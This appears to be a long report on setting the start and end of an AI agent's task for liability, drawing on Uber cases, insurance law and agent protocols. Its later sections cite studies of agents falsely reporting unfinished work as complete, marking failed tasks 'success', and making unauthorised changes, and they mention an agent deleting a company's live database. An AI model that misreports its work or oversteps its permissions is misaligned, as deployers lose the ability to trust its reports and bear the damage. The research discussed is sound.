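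The decision has limited authority because it is not a precedent and it contradicts a 2022 ruling by a California appeals court that Uber owed no duty to women attacked by impostor drivers. The state court asked whether the violence was a "necessary component" of Uber's business. The Ninth Circuit majority thought this test conflicted with California Supreme Court cases in which the court asked whether the defendant's whole conduct had created the risk. Judge Susan Graber dissented, arguing that federal judges had to follow the state ruling, especially after the California Supreme Court had declined to review it and then to answer a question from the Ninth Circuit.

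The majority has the better argument on whether Uber caused the risk, since an Uber decal is useful to an impostor only because Uber has taught passengers to trust it. Graber also makes a serious point about which court should decide. If the majority is right, a company can end someone's authority and still owe a duty over what it leaves with that person. An organisation that retires an AI agent without cancelling the agent's passwords would face a similar claim.

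### Rides that end early

The events that end a ride normally happen close together. In two California cases, a drunk passenger's ride stopped before reaching the destination, and the passenger later died in traffic. One passenger's family received $40 million, and the other's received nothing.

On 12 August 2023, Vu Tran picked up Emily Normandin-Parker and Luna Moore from a bar. Moore began to vomit, and Tran stopped on the small triangle of road beside a freeway exit. While he and Moore argued, Normandin-Parker wandered into traffic and a vehicle killed her. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reported that the arbitrator, retired judge Richard Stone, awarded $20 million to each of Normandin-Parker's parents and $300,000 to Moore. Stone found it hard to establish exactly what happened because neither Tran nor Moore was entirely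 credible.

Uber argued that Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that made its drivers independent contractors in California, protected it from vicarious liability. Stone replied that the main voter materials covered drivers' benefits but contained "not a word" on the companies' liability. He also rejected Uber's argument that it is merely a technology platform, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). Uber disagrees with the decision. An arbitration award binds the parties but not later courts, though other claimants will quote the reasoning.

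In the California Court of Appeal's *McGarry v. Uber Technologies* (2026), Stella Yeh asked her driver to let her out on a freeway after she had vomited in his car. He refused and offered to take her back to the pickup point. She cancelled the ride in the app while the car was moving and got out at a red light after they had left the freeway. At 12:55 a.m. she ordered another Uber, but she walked away when the driver called to her. At about 1:30 a motorist found her on a freeway ramp more than four miles away, and no one knows how she got there. She walked into traffic, and two cars hit her.

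The court assumed, without deciding, that Uber's drivers should have done more to protect her. It still ruled for Uber because her death was not among the risks of leaving her where she got out. Those risks might have included a fall on a dark street nearby, and they could have included freeway traffic if the driver had let her out on the freeway when she asked. The judges relied on a 1921 case in which a railway ejected a drunk passenger and another train hit him hours later, three-quarters of a mile away.

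Yeh cancelled before she left the car, so the ride ended in the app before her physical journey did. If she had died between the two, the parties would probably have disputed which event ended the ride. The court asked how closely her death followed from any carelessness, so it did not need to decide when the ride ended. It would presumably have reached the same answer if the driver had closed the fare an hour later. A court can use this test where no one agreed on a boundary beforehand, but it is much less useful to an insurer than a timestamp.

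### The assault trials of 2025 and 2026

Thousands of passengers have sued Uber over sexual assaults by drivers. The trials have been about whether drivers represent Uber and whether its safety measures were adequate. They have settled very little about when a ride ends, because in the leading case the passenger was on a trip when the driver allegedly attacked her.

In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found Uber negligent but decided that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the assault (Brown, *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims*, 2026). In February 2026 a federal jury in Arizona awarded Jaylynn Dean $8.5 million. The jury rejected her claims that Uber was negligent and that its app was defective, but found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent (Bloomberg Law, *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits*, 2026). A North Carolina trial ended with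 a $5,000 award.

Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL* reports that nearly 4,000 suits were pending in the consolidated federal litigation by July, and that Judge Charles Breyer said the results so far gave no clear guidance on Uber's alleged negligence. In the autumn, Uber settled the third federal test case, brought by a Texas woman, just before opening statements. Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) notes that passengers had won the previous two.

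The Arizona theory, apparent authority, makes the boundary depend partly on what the customer could see. JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* explains that a company can be liable under this theory if the company's own conduct leads a customer to reasonably believe that a contractor acts for it. A passenger still in the back seat has no reason to think the driver stopped representing Uber when he tapped "complete". But the theory is little help to a pedestrian like Sofia Liu, who had no dealings with Uber and no belief about whom the driver represented.

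### The same waiting hour under different rules

Courts and lawmakers have also disagreed on whether a driver waiting for a trip is working for the purposes of pay. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld a tribunal's finding that Uber's drivers were "workers", a legal category with rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber argued that drivers worked only while driving passengers to their destinations. The court held that the tribunal could count as work all the time a driver was logged on, within the licensed area, and ready and willing to accept trips.

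In the United States, drivers for the UberBLACK service in Philadelphia similarly sought pay for their time online in *Razak v. Uber*. A trial judge ruled in 2018 that they were independent contractors, noting that while online they could sleep, run errands or accept rides from other companies. The Third Circuit set that ruling aside in 2020 and sent the case back because the parties disputed important facts about Uber's control, including its power to take drivers offline when they ignored several requests in a row. It did not decide whether waiting was paid work.

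California's Proposition 22 uses two boundaries. It guarantees drivers at least 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for "engaged time", which runs from accepting a request to completing it and excludes any time spent on the request after the customer cancels. Under today's rule, Yeh's driver would have stopped accumulating engaged time while she was still in his car. The statute's accident insurance covers drivers while they are online, though it need not cover them while they are on a personal errand or carrying out another company's request.

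Suppose a driver is online for 40 hours in a week. She spends 15 hours waiting, five driving to pickups and 20 with passengers.

| Rule | What it determines | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|
| California section 5433 | Insurance for people the driver injures | 40, with lower limits for 15 of them |
| Proposition 22, accident insurance | Cover for the driver's own injuries | 40, less any personal errands |
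| Proposition 22, engaged time | Guaranteed earnings | 25 |
| *Uber v Aslam* | UK minimum wage | 40, if she was ready and willing to accept trips |

Suppose a driver is logged in for 40 hours in a week and engaged for 25 of them. If the minimum wage is $17, Proposition 22 guarantees her 120 percent of that, or $20.40, for each engaged hour. She gets $510 for the week, plus a mileage payment for her costs. Spread over all 40 hours, including the time she spent waiting, $510 is $12.75 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage.

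These rules can coexist because they have different purposes. An injured pedestrian needs compensation whether the driver was busy or idle, while a wage rule has to account for people who might log on and never accept a ride. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from *Aslam* that Uber is liable for a waiting driver's crash, or from "engaged time" that it isn't.

### What companies did when waiting cost them money

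A month after *Aslam*, Uber announced that it would pay UK drivers at least the minimum wage from the moment they accepted a trip. The guarantee did not cover the time drivers spent waiting for a trip, although the court had just upheld a finding that this counted as working time.

New York City's experience is more revealing because the city put waiting into a formula. From February 2019, the Taxi and Limousine Commission required companies to pay a minimum for each trip. It added $0.631 per mile and $0.287 per minute, then divided the total by the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' available time that they spend with passengers. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes:

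(7.5 × $0.631 + 30 × $0.287) ÷ 0.58 = $23.00

The 0.58 was the industry-wide rate. If drivers spent only half their time with passengers and the commission reset the rate to 0.50, the same trip would cost the company $26.69. The formula thus indirectly compensates drivers for waiting, because each trip costs the company more when drivers wait more.

A company can raise its utilisation rate by finding more passengers or by reducing the time that counts as waiting. In 2019 Lyft and then Uber began blocking New York drivers from logging on when demand was low. Both companies locked drivers out again in 2024, and they blamed the city's pay rules for the lockouts.

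Lockouts attract companies because they raise the share of drivers' available time that counts as spent carrying passengers. Suppose a company's drivers are available for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 500, a rate of 50 percent. If the company locks drivers out for 138 of the idle hours, the same 500 hours become 58 percent of 862. The company has carried no more passengers, and the drivers may still be sitting in their cars, waiting to be let back in. But the 138 hours no longer count, which removes the reason for raising the price of that trip by $3.69.

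Some lockouts probably served the city's aim of discouraging companies from signing up more drivers than they could keep busy. But a driver who had planned an eight-hour shift still waited just as long, and the company no longer counted some of that time as "available". Providers of AI agents would have the same incentive to undercount if they had to pay for harm while an agent was "available", since they control the software that records its status.

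### What the settlements left undecided

The published state appeal rulings in these disputes (*Marez*, *Kim* and the 2022 decision on impostor drivers) favour the companies. California trial courts must follow these rulings unless another published appeal decision conflicts with them. Injured people's wins carry less legal weight because they come from an arbitration, a non-precedential federal decision and jury verdicts that do not bind other cases.

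That record probably makes the companies' position look stronger than it is. Uber settled with the Liu family before a court ruled on whether it was liable while a driver waited for a ride request. In 2016 it also settled a suit by two passengers, months after a judge rejected its argument that it could not be liable for assaults by contractors, as Fortune (2016) reported. A company facing thousands of similar claims has good reason to settle cases that might set a precedent against it and to fight cases like *Marez*, where the driver had spent the day at another job.

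The courts have given a fairly firm answer on whether a company is vicariously liable for a driver who is off the app and on personal business. They have not decided the question for a driver who is logged on and waiting, or for one who is offline but demonstrably on the way to work. If a waiting driver hit a family like the Lius in California today, the required insurance would still not cover all their losses. To recover the rest from Uber, the family would have to make much the same argument about waiting drivers that the Lius made in 2014.

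## Choosing the events that start and end an agent's task

Uber and the Liu family disputed whether waiting counted as work because nobody had settled the question before the crash. A company that uses an AI agent can settle it in advance by naming one event that starts a task and another that ends it. A driver's app has only a handful of events to choose from, while an agent's job has at least eleven, which can be weeks apart.

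Someone drafting a boundary can go about it in this order:

1. List the events in the job, from the day the agent gets access to the day it loses it.
2. For each event, find out who controls it, whether it leaves a record, what harm would fall outside it, and how someone with money at stake could move it.
3. Pick a start and an end, then imagine a loss one minute before the start and another one minute after the end. If it seems absurd who would pay, pick again.
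4. Use the same two events in the provider's contract and in the insurance policy, so that no gap opens between them.

Suppose a dental clinic is changing its booking system. A week ago it gave a provider's agent keys to the old and new calendars. On Monday at 09:00 the practice manager tells the agent to copy 900 appointments across and text each patient a confirmation. The agent starts reading the old calendar at 09:02 and proposes a plan, which the manager approves at 09:20. It writes the first appointment to the new calendar at 09:25, and at 10:00 it reports that the job is complete. But a script it started is still sending texts from the old calendar, and at 10:10 reception begins moving appointments in the new one. From 10:30 until it stops at 10:40, the script texts 60 patients times that are no longer right. The patients turn up at the wrong hours, and the clinic loses £4,000 of treatment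 time.

### Start events

| Event, with its time at the clinic | Who controls it | Record | What it leaves uncovered | How a party could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials granted (a week earlier) | Deployer's administrator | Usually, in an access log | Acts under other keys | Deployer reuses an old key so that the provider is always on risk |
| Schedule fires (none here) | Whoever set the schedule | Yes, if the scheduler keeps a log | Jobs that a person starts by hand | Either side moves a risky job outside the covered hours |
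| Instruction given (09:00) | User | Yes, a stored message with a time | Anything the agent does unprompted | User later stretches an old, vague message to fit new work |
| Plan approved (09:20) | User | Yes, if the software requires a click | Everything the agent does to prepare the plan | Provider has the agent do more of the job as "planning" |
| First tool call (09:02) | Agent, through the provider's design | Yes, in the provider's log | Little, beyond a misread instruction | Provider decides what its log counts as a tool call |
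| First outside effect (09:25) | Agent and the system it changes | Only if that system logs changes | Leaks and overloads while the agent is reading | Either side disputes which effect came first |

For most purposes, an agent's task should start later than the moment it gets access. The clinic's agent had access for a week before anyone asked it to do anything, and a provider that is responsible for the whole week will charge for it.

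The first outside effect is too late to mark the start of the task. While it was reading, the agent could have locked the old calendar so that reception could not book anyone, or copied patients' details to an unauthorized service. The parties might then argue over whether a lock or a copy counts as an outside effect.

One advantage of starting a task when a person approves the agent's plan is that the person takes responsibility at a recorded moment. But an agent usually has to gather information before it can propose a plan, so its first tool call often comes before the approval. At the clinic, the 18 minutes before approval would not belong to any task.

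The user's instruction is the best single event to mark the start of a task, since the user controls it and the software stores it. But a schedule or another task can also trigger one, with no instruction from the user. The *Prompt Lifecycle* in the version 2 preview of the Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to code editors, also lets an agent start work without a prompt, for example to follow up on a finished background task. A sensible default is therefore to count the task as starting at the instruction or the agent's first tool call for that task, whichever comes first. Neither the user nor the provider could then delay the start alone.

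### End events

| Event, with its time at the clinic | Who controls it | Record | What it leaves uncovered | How a party could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's completion message (10:00) | Agent, through the provider's design | Yes | Whatever is still running or unfinished | Provider builds an agent that reports early |
| Verified result (10:05) | Whoever writes the check | Yes, if the check stores its output | Everything the check doesn't test | Provider picks an easy test, or deployer picks an impossible one |
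| Last process stopped (10:40) | Agent and the systems where it started work | Scattered over several logs | Errors that do harm with nothing running | Provider hands the process to another program |
| User's acceptance (11:00) | User | Only if the software asks for it | Harm after a hasty approval | User never replies, or the software treats silence as a yes |
| Credentials revoked (17:00) | Deployer's administrator | Usually | Work that continues under other keys | Deployer leaves the key live |

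The wrong texts went out from 10:30. If the task ended with the agent's message or with the check, the texts fall outside the task and the clinic bears the £4,000. If it ended with any of the other three events, the texts fall inside the task, and a provider that promised to pay for acts during a task has to pay.

The check at 10:05 was a program that compared the two calendars and found all 900 appointments in both. This was a good test of the copying, but it didn't cover the texts. Whoever writes the test decides how much of the job has to be right before the task can end.

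The main strength of acceptance as the end of a task is that it comes from the person who wanted the work. But that person may accept the work without checking it. A user who knows that the provider's promise lasts until acceptance also has a good reason not to accept.

The end of the last process is closer to what the clinic cares about, because a stopped script can't send any more texts, but it is hard to establish from outside. The agent's script ran on the clinic's server and its messages went through a texting company, so the evidence is in two places, and the provider may not be able to read either. The harm can also continue after the last process stops, because a wrong calendar entry still misleads people.

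Revocation has the clearest record of the five, but it measures how tidy the deployer's administrator is rather than when the work ended.

### What agent protocols record

Agent protocols define their own end events because software needs a signal to stop waiting for an answer. Agent2Agent (A2A) has nine task states, two of which Ghumare calls interrupted because the task needs either more input or authorisation. Neither state is final, so a task that is waiting for a person stays open.

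Completed is a final state, so a client that tries to cancel a completed task gets an error. If the clinic's agent had run under A2A and a receptionist had noticed the wrong texts at 10:35, a request to cancel the task would have failed because the agent had marked it completed at 10:00, even though its script was still sending texts.

Google Cloud defines the completed state to mean that the task has finished successfully. Each status carries the time when the system recorded it, which may not be when the work stopped.

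A correction can make it unclear whether the agent has one task or two. According to *life of a task*, a page of A2A documentation, a request to refine a finished task's result begins a new interaction, which can share the old task's context identifier and refer to that task. If the manager writes at 11:00 that the texts were wrong and the agent should send them again, A2A may record two tasks where the clinic would see one job. A contract that uses A2A's task boundaries has to specify whether a correction is part of the original task.

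In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, a task is only a single tool call that takes a long time, such as converting a video. The server that runs the tool decides whether to create a task. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that MCP introduced tasks as an experiment in November 2025 and moved them into an official extension in its version of 28 July 2026. That version is still current, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

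The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five task statuses: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. A task can be "completed" even if its tool call returned an error, because "failed" is only for a breakdown in the protocol's own messaging. For example, the status is "completed" when a payment tool replies that the bank has refused the card.

Cancellation is just as weak a sign that the work has ended. A server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work, and the client may delete all its records of the task as soon as it sends the request. The server may also discard the task when the task's time-to-live runs out. The specification's examples set the time-to-live at one minute in one place and an hour in another.

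None of these statuses legally ends anything by itself. They exist so that a program can tell when to stop checking for updates, whereas a court or an insurer needs to know whether the provider had done what it promised, whether the agent still had permission, or whether the damage came from the work. A correct "completed" signal can still be the wrong answer to any of those questions. The status also comes from software that one of the parties built, and a patient who got a wrong text never agreed to be bound by it. The clinic and the provider could agree that a task ends when its A2A status changes to completed, which would bind the two of them but would also let the provider's software determine when the provider's obligation ends.

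Payment protocols add an end point that someone sets when the task begins. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, uses signed digital records called mandates to state what an agent may buy and pay for. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* links a checkout mandate to a payment mandate and describes how the parties can use them as evidence in a dispute.

According to the payments company Eco, a user who won't be there to approve the final purchase signs an open mandate that sets limits. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate with its own key, and the verifying parties check the closed mandate against every limit in the open one. Eco says the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the job.

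Suppose a user signs a mandate on Friday for two concert tickets costing up to £120, expiring at 18:00 on Sunday. A purchase at 17:50 can pass the expiry check and one at 18:10 should fail, whatever progress the agent has reported. Expiry is harder to manipulate than any reported status because neither the agent nor its provider can change the time afterwards. However, it ends only the agent's power to pay, so the agent could keep emailing ticket sellers after that.

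### How often agents report unfinished work as finished

An agent's completion message would still be a convenient end event if agents rarely sent it too early. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using twelve models and five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each set was small enough for every model to handle at once. The scoring was lenient, since an agent got credit for a whole file if it saw one line that appeared nowhere else.

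In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. At the end of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8 percent of cases and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. More than a third of all runs therefore ended with a false claim of a full review.

Runs with an explicit false claim missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for runs that touched every file. In a further experiment on six of the models, telling the agent to share the work among subagents improved coverage. But when the review was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

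These rates are probably too high for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thoroughness because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent work.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from recorded sessions of real work between developers and coding agents and compared each with the records of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37 percent). The share that falsely announce a finished task is probably lower, because some of these claims would not affect when a task ended. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved, while others were slips such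 as a wrong count of to-do items.

Passing tests does not always show that a task is finished. In one of the challenged cases, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The change that the developer wanted to update stayed as it was. The agent had in fact passed the tests, but a rule that ended the task at that point would have ended it before delivery.

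Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using a program to check whether the final state of the environment met the task's requirements. Agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of those failures, or 36 percent, the agent told the customer that it had done the job, for instance that it had issued a refund when it had not. These cases make up about 6 percent of all the conversations, which is a better guide than the 36 percent figure to how often a deployer would meet the problem.

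False success accounted for only 3 percent of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently, compared with 45 percent in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks. This is weak evidence that independent verification reduces false success, because it comes from one domain and telecom tasks may differ in other ways. Still, it supports choosing an end event that the agent doesn't control.

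Advani also examined a benchmark of older models in which agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome, so a provider that shipped either one would never record a failed task. Advani excluded those two designs. In the other two, 76 percent of the failed tasks with a recorded status were marked "success".

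Asking a second AI model to read the conversation is not a reliable fix. None of the AI judges Advani tried on the customer-service conversations scored above 0.65, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident closing messages misled them. Yang and colleagues did much better with a detector that checks each claim in a report against the agent's records. It caught 87 percent of the false claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The studies used different data and models of different ages, so the method may explain only part of the gap.

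Some completion reports are true in a sense the user didn't intend. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that changing the agent's context, including who was responsible for the job, raised false completion reports from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. A model in that position may use "completed" to mean that the assistant has nothing left to do, even though the user's task is unfinished.

The agent may also never send a message saying it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) covers embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept navigating. If a task ended only with the agent's message, about half of those successful tasks would still count as unfinished.

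### Existing rules for when work ends

Insurers, courts and regulators have already had to decide when other kinds of work end. Their rules lead to different conclusions when applied to the clinic's texts.

A standard American general liability policy separates damage from a contractor's work in progress from damage after the work is complete, and gives each its own overall limit. Some contractors have no cover for completed work. Under the definition of completed operations, work is complete at the earliest of three times:

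- when the contractor has finished everything in the contract
- when the contractor has finished everything at one site, if the contract covers several
- when anyone except another contractor on the same project puts that part of the work to its intended use

Work that still needs correction or repair counts as complete if it is otherwise finished.

Reception began using the new calendar at 10:10, so under this definition the copying was complete 50 minutes before the manager accepted it. The definition is harder to apply to the texts. If they were a separate part of the work, that part was unfinished until 10:40 and the wrong texts fell within the job. If the copying and the texts were one piece of work, reception's use of the calendar completed all of it. The policy would probably not pay for lost treatment time, because it covers injury and property damage, but a drafter could borrow the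 definition.

A rule that ends the work at the earliest of several events does little harm to a contractor who has bought both kinds of cover, since the loss only counts against a different limit. A contractor without the second kind loses protection as soon as the first of those events occurs.

Vehicle insurance has a closer parallel. Policies cover the use of a truck, including unloading, and American courts developed two tests for when unloading ends. Under the "coming to rest" test, unloading ends once the goods have left the truck and come to rest. Under the "complete operation" test, it lasts until the goods reach the place of delivery. Suppose a driver puts a fridge down on the pavement, then carries it upstairs and injures a tenant on the way. The injury happened during unloading only under the complete-operation test.

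Most courts that have chosen between the tests prefer complete operation. Standard commercial vehicle and general liability policies now both refer to the place of final delivery, so coverage under one starts roughly where coverage under the other stops. California's two ride-hailing sections don't quite match in this way.

At the clinic, the appointments had come to rest in the new calendar by 10:00, so the coming-to-rest test would end the task then. But the manager also wanted the patients to know their times, and the last text went out at 10:40, so the complete-operation test keeps the wrong texts inside the task. Applying this second test requires deciding what the final destination was, which depends on the manager's instruction rather than any software status.

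The Restatement (Third) of Agency is an influential summary, from the American Law Institute, of US law on people who act for others. Under section 3.11, the end of an agent's actual authority does not by itself end the agent's apparent authority. Apparent authority lasts until an outsider who deals with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

Suppose the clinic's manager tells the AI agent at 11:00 to order no more texts. At 15:00 the agent orders another 5,000 from the texting company, which has accepted its orders all week and has heard nothing about the change. If the rule applied, the company could probably hold the clinic to the order. The section was written for agents who are legal persons, so a court would have to extend it or reach the same result by treating the order as the clinic's own. The clinic and the provider may agree that the task ended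 at 11:00, but they have to notify the texting company to end it for that company as well.

A system that automates driving can switch itself off moments before a collision, so a reporting rule that covered only systems still on at impact would miss some crashes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, therefore issued an order in 2021 requiring companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. The third amended version, which took effect in June 2025, eased some reporting duties but kept the 30-second window. A report under the order doesn't settle who was at fault.

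A 30-second window after the clinic agent's message would have closed almost half an hour before the wrong texts, while a one-hour window would have included them. Thirty seconds suits cars because a driving error usually becomes a crash quickly. An agent's error can take minutes or months to do damage, so a drafter would have to set the window separately for each kind of job.

### A later-of rule, and how to close it

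An earliest-of rule is risky for agents, because one premature message can end the task. California's ride-hailing statute instead uses "whichever is later", and an agent's contract can do the same. The task would then end once the deployer has accepted the result and the last process that the agent started for the job has stopped. At the clinic, the task would end at 11:00 and so include the wrong texts.

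The rule protects the parties only if different people control the two events. If it used the later of the agent's message and the agent's own list of running processes, the provider would control both, and one bug could shift the timing of both.

This holds even if agents usually report accurately. When a report is true, the processes have normally stopped and the deployer can accept right away, so the later event comes soon after the earlier one and the provider gives up little. The rule is a significant burden mainly when the agent has reported too early.

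But a task under this rule may never end. The manager may leave the clinic without accepting the work. A process may hang for months. The hotel's pool timer repeats daily and has no last run. Cancelling may not help, since an MCP server can acknowledge the request and keep running. A provider could have an open obligation for every job it had ever done, and its insurer would struggle to price the policy without knowing how many tasks were still open.

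A long stop, or final deadline, would keep the task from staying open indefinitely. The task would end at the later of the two events, but no later than, say, 14 days after the agent's message, and a deployer who hadn't objected by then would count as having accepted. An expiry date on the agent's access could serve the same purpose if the keys actually stopped working that day. The completed-operations definition has a similar limit, because work that a contractor abandons no longer counts as in progress.

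The long stop also reopens part of the gap. With a 14-day limit, the hotel's daily timer floods the flat during the task, but a monthly timer would flood it after the task had ended, and the hotel would again have no claim under the provider's promise.

One answer is to start the 14 days only when the agent delivers an accurate list of everything it has left running or scheduled. The hotel's agent did not mention the timer, so the 14 days would not have begun. An honest provider could then close most of its tasks on time. Its promise would stay open-ended only where its agent had left something off the list, which the provider is better placed than the hotel to prevent. An insurer may refuse to cover even this narrow promise without a final date. The parties would then have to set one and agree who pays for damage after it.

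## Assigning side effects that fall before or after the task

An agent's work can still do damage after the provider's promise ends. Some of that damage starts with a choice someone made before the task began.

### Keys, settings and memory from earlier work

Suppose three things happened at the dental clinic before Monday's task. The administrator was in a hurry and gave the agent a key that could delete whole calendars, although the job only required it to read and write appointments. On Friday the provider's engineer switched off the new calendar's double-booking warning to run a test, and forgot to switch it back on. In June, while arranging holiday cover, the agent had saved a note that Dr Shah's check-ups take 20 minutes. The note was correct then, but the check-ups have taken 40 minutes since September.

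On Monday the agent relies on the note and puts 30 of Dr Shah's check-ups into slots that are too short. The note came from the June task, but it did no harm until the agent used it, and Monday was the last chance to check it. The loss therefore belongs to Monday's task. If the agent used the key on Monday to delete a calendar, that loss would belong to Monday's task too.

The warning is different because the agent never relies on it. On Wednesday a receptionist books two patients into one slot, and nothing on her screen stops her. The agent didn't cause this, so defining where its tasks begin and end can't settle who is responsible. The clinic would have to complain about the engineer's work.

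A workable rule is that something left over from earlier becomes part of a task when the agent uses it for that task. This is hard on the provider if the clinic's staff gave the agent the wrong length for a check-up, so a contract might exclude errors in information the deployer supplied. The rule settles only the timing, so the administrator may still have been careless when she handed over the key.

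### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how far back to look when software acts on a choice someone made months before. The case involved trading programs rather than AI agents, and the dispute was over whether a mistake had undone a contract.

B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's software, written mostly by its director Maxime Boonen, calculated its prices from the orders on the exchange. The software could not run without those orders, so by June 2016 Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

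On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed nearly all the market-making orders on its exchange. The program lost its feed of outside prices, and the number of orders fell. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

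Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 knew about. A contract can fail if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place. The majority therefore examined what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They included the time after he wrote it because a programmer might learn of someone's mistake and leave the software running to profit from it. Boonen had not set the fallback price to exploit anyone's error, and he did not know that Quoine's system had failed until after the trades. He emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after that period had ended. B2C2 won its contract claim.

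IMDA's paper summarises the test as what the programmer knew when the program was written. The judgment covers a longer period, which would make a difference for an agent. Suppose the clinic's administrator doesn't know when she sets up the agent that the key can delete calendars. She learns this on Thursday and leaves the key active until Monday. Under the majority's approach, her knowledge on Thursday would count.

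Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, because he thought it unrealistic to ask what Boonen could have foreseen ten months earlier. Any trader would have recognised a serious error at once, as Boonen did, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to reverse the trades. But a court could refuse to reverse a trade if B2C2's software had since sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

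Both tests are difficult to apply to AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace the price back to something Boonen had chosen, but nobody writes an agent's individual choices. IMDA's group worried that under the majority's test a company could avoid liability by saying its agent had behaved unexpectedly. The group also thought Mance's test would make contracts less certain, because the result would depend on what a court considered commercially reasonable.

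A modified version of the majority's test might still work. The judges said programmers need not be prophets, and asked about the type of mistake rather than its exact details. For an agent, a court could ask whether the person who supplied the key knew, or should have known, that the agent could do that type of damage with it. Some of the Singapore group suggested that everyone who builds or uses an agent might have foreseen unexpected behaviour, because agents are known to be unpredictable. That goes too far, since foreseeability would then no longer limit anyone's liability.

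### Effects that appear after the task

Suppose an agent pays a £900 invoice, gets no reply from the bank and pays it again. The bookkeeper finds the second payment at the end of the month and asks for the money back. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) considers three possible sources of such duplicates: the model, the software that runs it, and the terms on which a tool accepts requests. A different company may supply each of these, so knowing when the second payment went out is not enough to tell who was at fault.

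A leaked patient record can't be recalled, though the clinic can warn the patient. Published content can be only partly withdrawn. The clinic can take down a false statement about a rival dentist, but it can't retrieve the copies, and the statement does harm for as long as people read it. English defamation law normally counts the one-year limit for a claim from first publication, so each new reader doesn't start a new deadline.

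The idea of measuring side effects comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) credits Amodei and colleagues with listing side effects among the ways an AI system could cause accidents.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how often agents that use tools make changes nobody authorised. The researchers wrote 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user's request permitted. If the user asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, for example, cancelling the whole series was a violation. A program checked every change the agent made against the list, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own report or on another model's assessment.

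Eleven models attempted every task, for 2,211 runs in total. The agent made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models may do better. It was 9.4 percent when the item stood alone, and 21 to 22 percent when the item was part of a series or thread or had related records in another tool.

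The researchers also found unauthorised changes in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the user's goal. That figure is misleading because it includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. Those tasks had no goal to meet, so every run of them counted as meeting it. For the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1 percent. At that rate, an agent that does 50 jobs a day would make unauthorised changes in about two of them. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary work, since the researchers built a trap into every task.

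In 7.6 percent of all runs, people outside the organisation could see the unauthorised change, for instance because the agent had emailed the wrong person. A deployer can usually correct its own calendar but can't unsend an email. Even a reversible change may go unnoticed for some time. An agent may cancel a series of meetings, finish on time and report success, and nobody may realise until the next meeting doesn't take place. The study counted unauthorised changes, not harm, so it doesn't show how many of the changes would have cost anyone money.

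### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

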